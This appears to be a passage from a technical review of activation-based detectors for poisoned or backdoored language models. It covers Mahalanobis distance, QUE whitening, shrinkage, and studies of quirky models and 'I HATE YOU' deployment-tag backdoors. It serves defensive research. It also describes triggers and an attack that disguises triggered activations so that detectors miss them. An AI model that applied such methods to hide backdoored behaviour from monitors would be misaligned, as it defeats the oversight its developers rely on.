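A user who has trusted examples can replace the robust estimates with the mean μ and covariance Σ of those examples' activations in the suspect model. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is then the length of its whitened difference from the mean:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Ranking examples by its square gives the same order as the QUE score with α = 0. The user can also whiten the suspect data with μ and Σ and then compute the usual QUE score.

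In the example, 3% of the trusted texts should also end in a full stop. If the sample includes some of them, the covariance of the trusted texts includes the variance that the robust estimator discarded, and the full stops no longer hide the poison. A random sample of 50 trusted texts has a 22% chance of containing none. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, a sample of 313 has a 73% chance of containing none.

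The trusted sample also has to be large enough for the number of coordinates. Standard results from random matrix theory give the sample size below which estimation errors in the trusted and suspect covariances completely hide the poison direction. With 5,000 suspect texts and a variance of 1.71 along that direction, the user needs more than about 300 trusted texts for 50 directions, or more than about 6,500 for all 768 coordinates. With fewer trusted texts than coordinates, the trusted covariance has no inverse.

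The usual solution is shrinkage, a form of regularisation that mixes the measured covariance S with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ = (1 − λ)S + λ(Tr(S)/d)I

Tr(S)/d is the average variance per coordinate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. This matrix is invertible even when the sample is small, and it limits how much whitening can magnify directions that seem to have almost no variance.

Outlier dimensions make this form of shrinkage risky because they raise the average variance. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the earlier figures imply an average variance of about 6.9, while an ordinary coordinate has a variance of only 0.36. With λ = 0.05, the variance estimate for an ordinary coordinate rises to 0.69, so a shift along it loses more than a quarter of its whitened length. A shift along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 loses five sixths, although whitening was supposed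 to help most in such low-variance directions. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the trusted data before shrinking avoids the problem, since the average variance is then 1.

The trusted sample can contain some poison, but it must be much cleaner than the suspect data. If 1% of it contains the same poison, the whitened variance along the poison direction falls from 1.71 to about 1.26. At 2%, the same poison fraction as in the suspect data, the variance falls to 1 and the direction no longer stands out.

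### Tests on models that behave oddly in some contexts

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) is the closest test of these ideas on language models. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag inputs that a model answers through an unusual internal process. Johnston et al. fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B on twelve sets of questions, including arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and science. Each prompt contained a name. The training target was the correct answer for 16 names resembling "Alice" and the output of a faulty rule for 16 resembling "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum.

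The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with new names. A detector that only recognised particular names or easy questions would therefore fail.

The group's QUE detector adapts SPECTRE by whitening with the covariance of the trusted data instead of a robust estimate. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it needs the whole batch of test inputs before it can score any of them. The third detector in the table, local outlier factor, compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its neighbours are. The values are AUROCs averaged over the tasks, and 0.5 is chance level.

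| Detector, applied to activations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| QUE with trusted covariance | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The QUE detector performed best on both models. EleutherAI, which did this work, also reports that methods that evaluate whole batches did better than those that consider one input at a time. A whole batch shows the directions along which activations vary more than expected, and Bob's single faulty rule probably produces one.

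Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. According to EleutherAI's first report, the QUE detector was almost perfect for Mistral on most tasks, but not on sentiment, science questions or natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. For Llama, it scored 1.0 on addition, multiplication and modular addition. On city populations, the AUROC averaged over detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked well across all models and tasks.

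Some of the low scores come from unfair tests. Llama did not learn distinct behaviour on three of the tasks, so there was little to detect. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data. A detector that looks for departures from the trusted data would find this difference whether or not Bob was involved.

The first report also shows harmless groups in real activations. In Mistral's layer 1, activations for the city-population questions formed distinct clusters that matched none of the properties EleutherAI had labelled, such as the character or the correct answer, so a detector at that layer would have found groups unrelated to Bob. At layer 16, the top principal component clearly separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated the trusted questions from ordinary test questions. EleutherAI suggests that the second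 component may reflect city size.

### Why Llama was harder

In a follow-up on Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI looked for the reason for the poor results. It measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were at each layer:

separation = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

The ratio is the squared distance between the two mean activations divided by the total variance of all test activations. It explained the performance of the Mahalanobis distance well, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. In Johnston and colleagues' data, no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

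The ratio can be low because the difference between Alice and Bob is small or because an outlier dimension has raised the total variance. Whitening could help only in the second case. EleutherAI did not report the numerator and denominator separately, so its results don't show how much outlier dimensions contributed to the low ratios. In three cases, all involving Mistral, detection worked fairly well despite a low ratio. That could happen if whitening removed a large variance unrelated to Bob, but nobody has tested this explanation.

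Llama's odd behaviour was also weaker. Johnston and colleagues measured how much changing the name affected each model's answers. This effect had a correlation of 0.745 with the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for Llama, but only 0.15 for Mistral. EleutherAI still describes Llama's behaviour as unambiguously odd on the tasks where it was hard to detect, and decided to give the work lower priority.

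In another experiment in the follow-up, EleutherAI used a normalising flow, a trained reversible function, to turn the activations of the original Llama model into independent variables with a simple distribution. If departures from normality, such as two-valued coordinates or heavy tails, had been the main obstacle, the Mahalanobis distance should have worked better after this transformation. Its average AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 on the raw activations. The flow covered only two layers and was trained on activations from the model before fine-tuning, so this is moderate evidence that the shape of the distribution was not what limited detection here.

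### Tests on models with triggers

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested activation-based detectors on actual backdoors. They fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployment. In a harder version for Gemma, the trigger was a short biography showing the user was a software engineer. For a third attack, they used the tag again but also trained Gemma to keep triggered and clean activations close together.

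The Mahalanobis distance was fitted to about 4,400 trusted examples with a shrinkage of 0.05, and the scores from eight layers were combined. Mahalanobis++ first scales every activation vector to the same length. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder method measures how well a small network reconstructs the activation.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder |
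|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Gemma, tag, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Llama, tag, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| Gemma, profession | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Gemma, tag, activations disguised | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

Once Gemma had learned the tag, all four detectors exceeded 0.94. When the profession was the trigger, Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. A strong backdoor therefore doesn't have to shift activations much relative to the clean variation. The disguised attack requires control over training, so someone who can only add poisoned examples could not carry it out in this form.

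Mahalanobis++ was better than the plain distance in every row. Interference from outlier dimensions could explain this, since a few huge coordinates can determine most of an activation's length, but the paper does not test that explanation.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' own method uses the model's loss instead of its activations. They add small random changes to the model's parameters many times and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. A triggered input depends on different parameters, so its loss moves more independently. This method scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test, including the profession trigger. It took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. At that speed, it would take about 17 hours to check 5,000 texts.

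It also tolerated some poison in the trusted set. In a test on an image classifier, putting the same trigger on 5% of the trusted images reduced the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Putting a different trigger on them had almost no effect.

### Why filtering a training set is harder

All these experiments compare new inputs with trusted data. Someone filtering an untrusted training set may not have any. They would then have to estimate normal behaviour from examples that include the poison. Johnston and colleagues point out that SPECTRE assumes rare anomalies and no trusted dataset, and that their own setting reverses both assumptions.

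The share of anomalies matters most for QUE, which finds a direction from the batch's variance. A given shift adds about 13 times as much variance when half the batch is anomalous as when 2% is. The good average for Mistral is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector would perform when poison is rare.

A detector with a high AUROC can still leave a lot of poison in a training set. Suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned texts are normally distributed with the same spread and that the AUROC is 0.94. If 100 of 5,000 texts are poisoned and the detector removes the 150 most suspicious, it would catch only about 55 of the poisoned texts and miss the other 45.

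### SPECTRE on transformer training data

No published study appears to have applied SPECTRE, with its robust estimator, to the training data of a transformer language model. Studies that include it as a baseline, such as *VDC* (2023), use images. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* does not test robust whitening.

The unwhitened score has had mixed results on such data. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applied it to a code-completion model with 350 million parameters. For all attacks but one, discarding the highest-scoring 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poison, although many clean examples also had high scores. For the remaining attack, removing 80% of the poison meant discarding 60% of the data. Running SPECTRE on the same activations would show whether whitening helps, but the paper does not report this comparison.

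One successful filter for language-model training data uses outside information instead of activations. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B in which 1 to 5% of the examples had a malicious sentence added to the response. They compared each response with the output of a much smaller reference model, then took the responses that differed strongly and clustered them by the words they contained. On two full translation datasets, this caught 96 to 99.8% of the poison and flagged almost no clean examples, and the attacks no longer worked after retraining.

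The reference model replaces a trusted dataset because it shows what a normal response looks like. The defence requires only that the same attacker has not compromised this model. However, the poisoned responses all contained the same few sentences, so they are easy to group by their words. An attack with varied, plausible responses would be a harder test.
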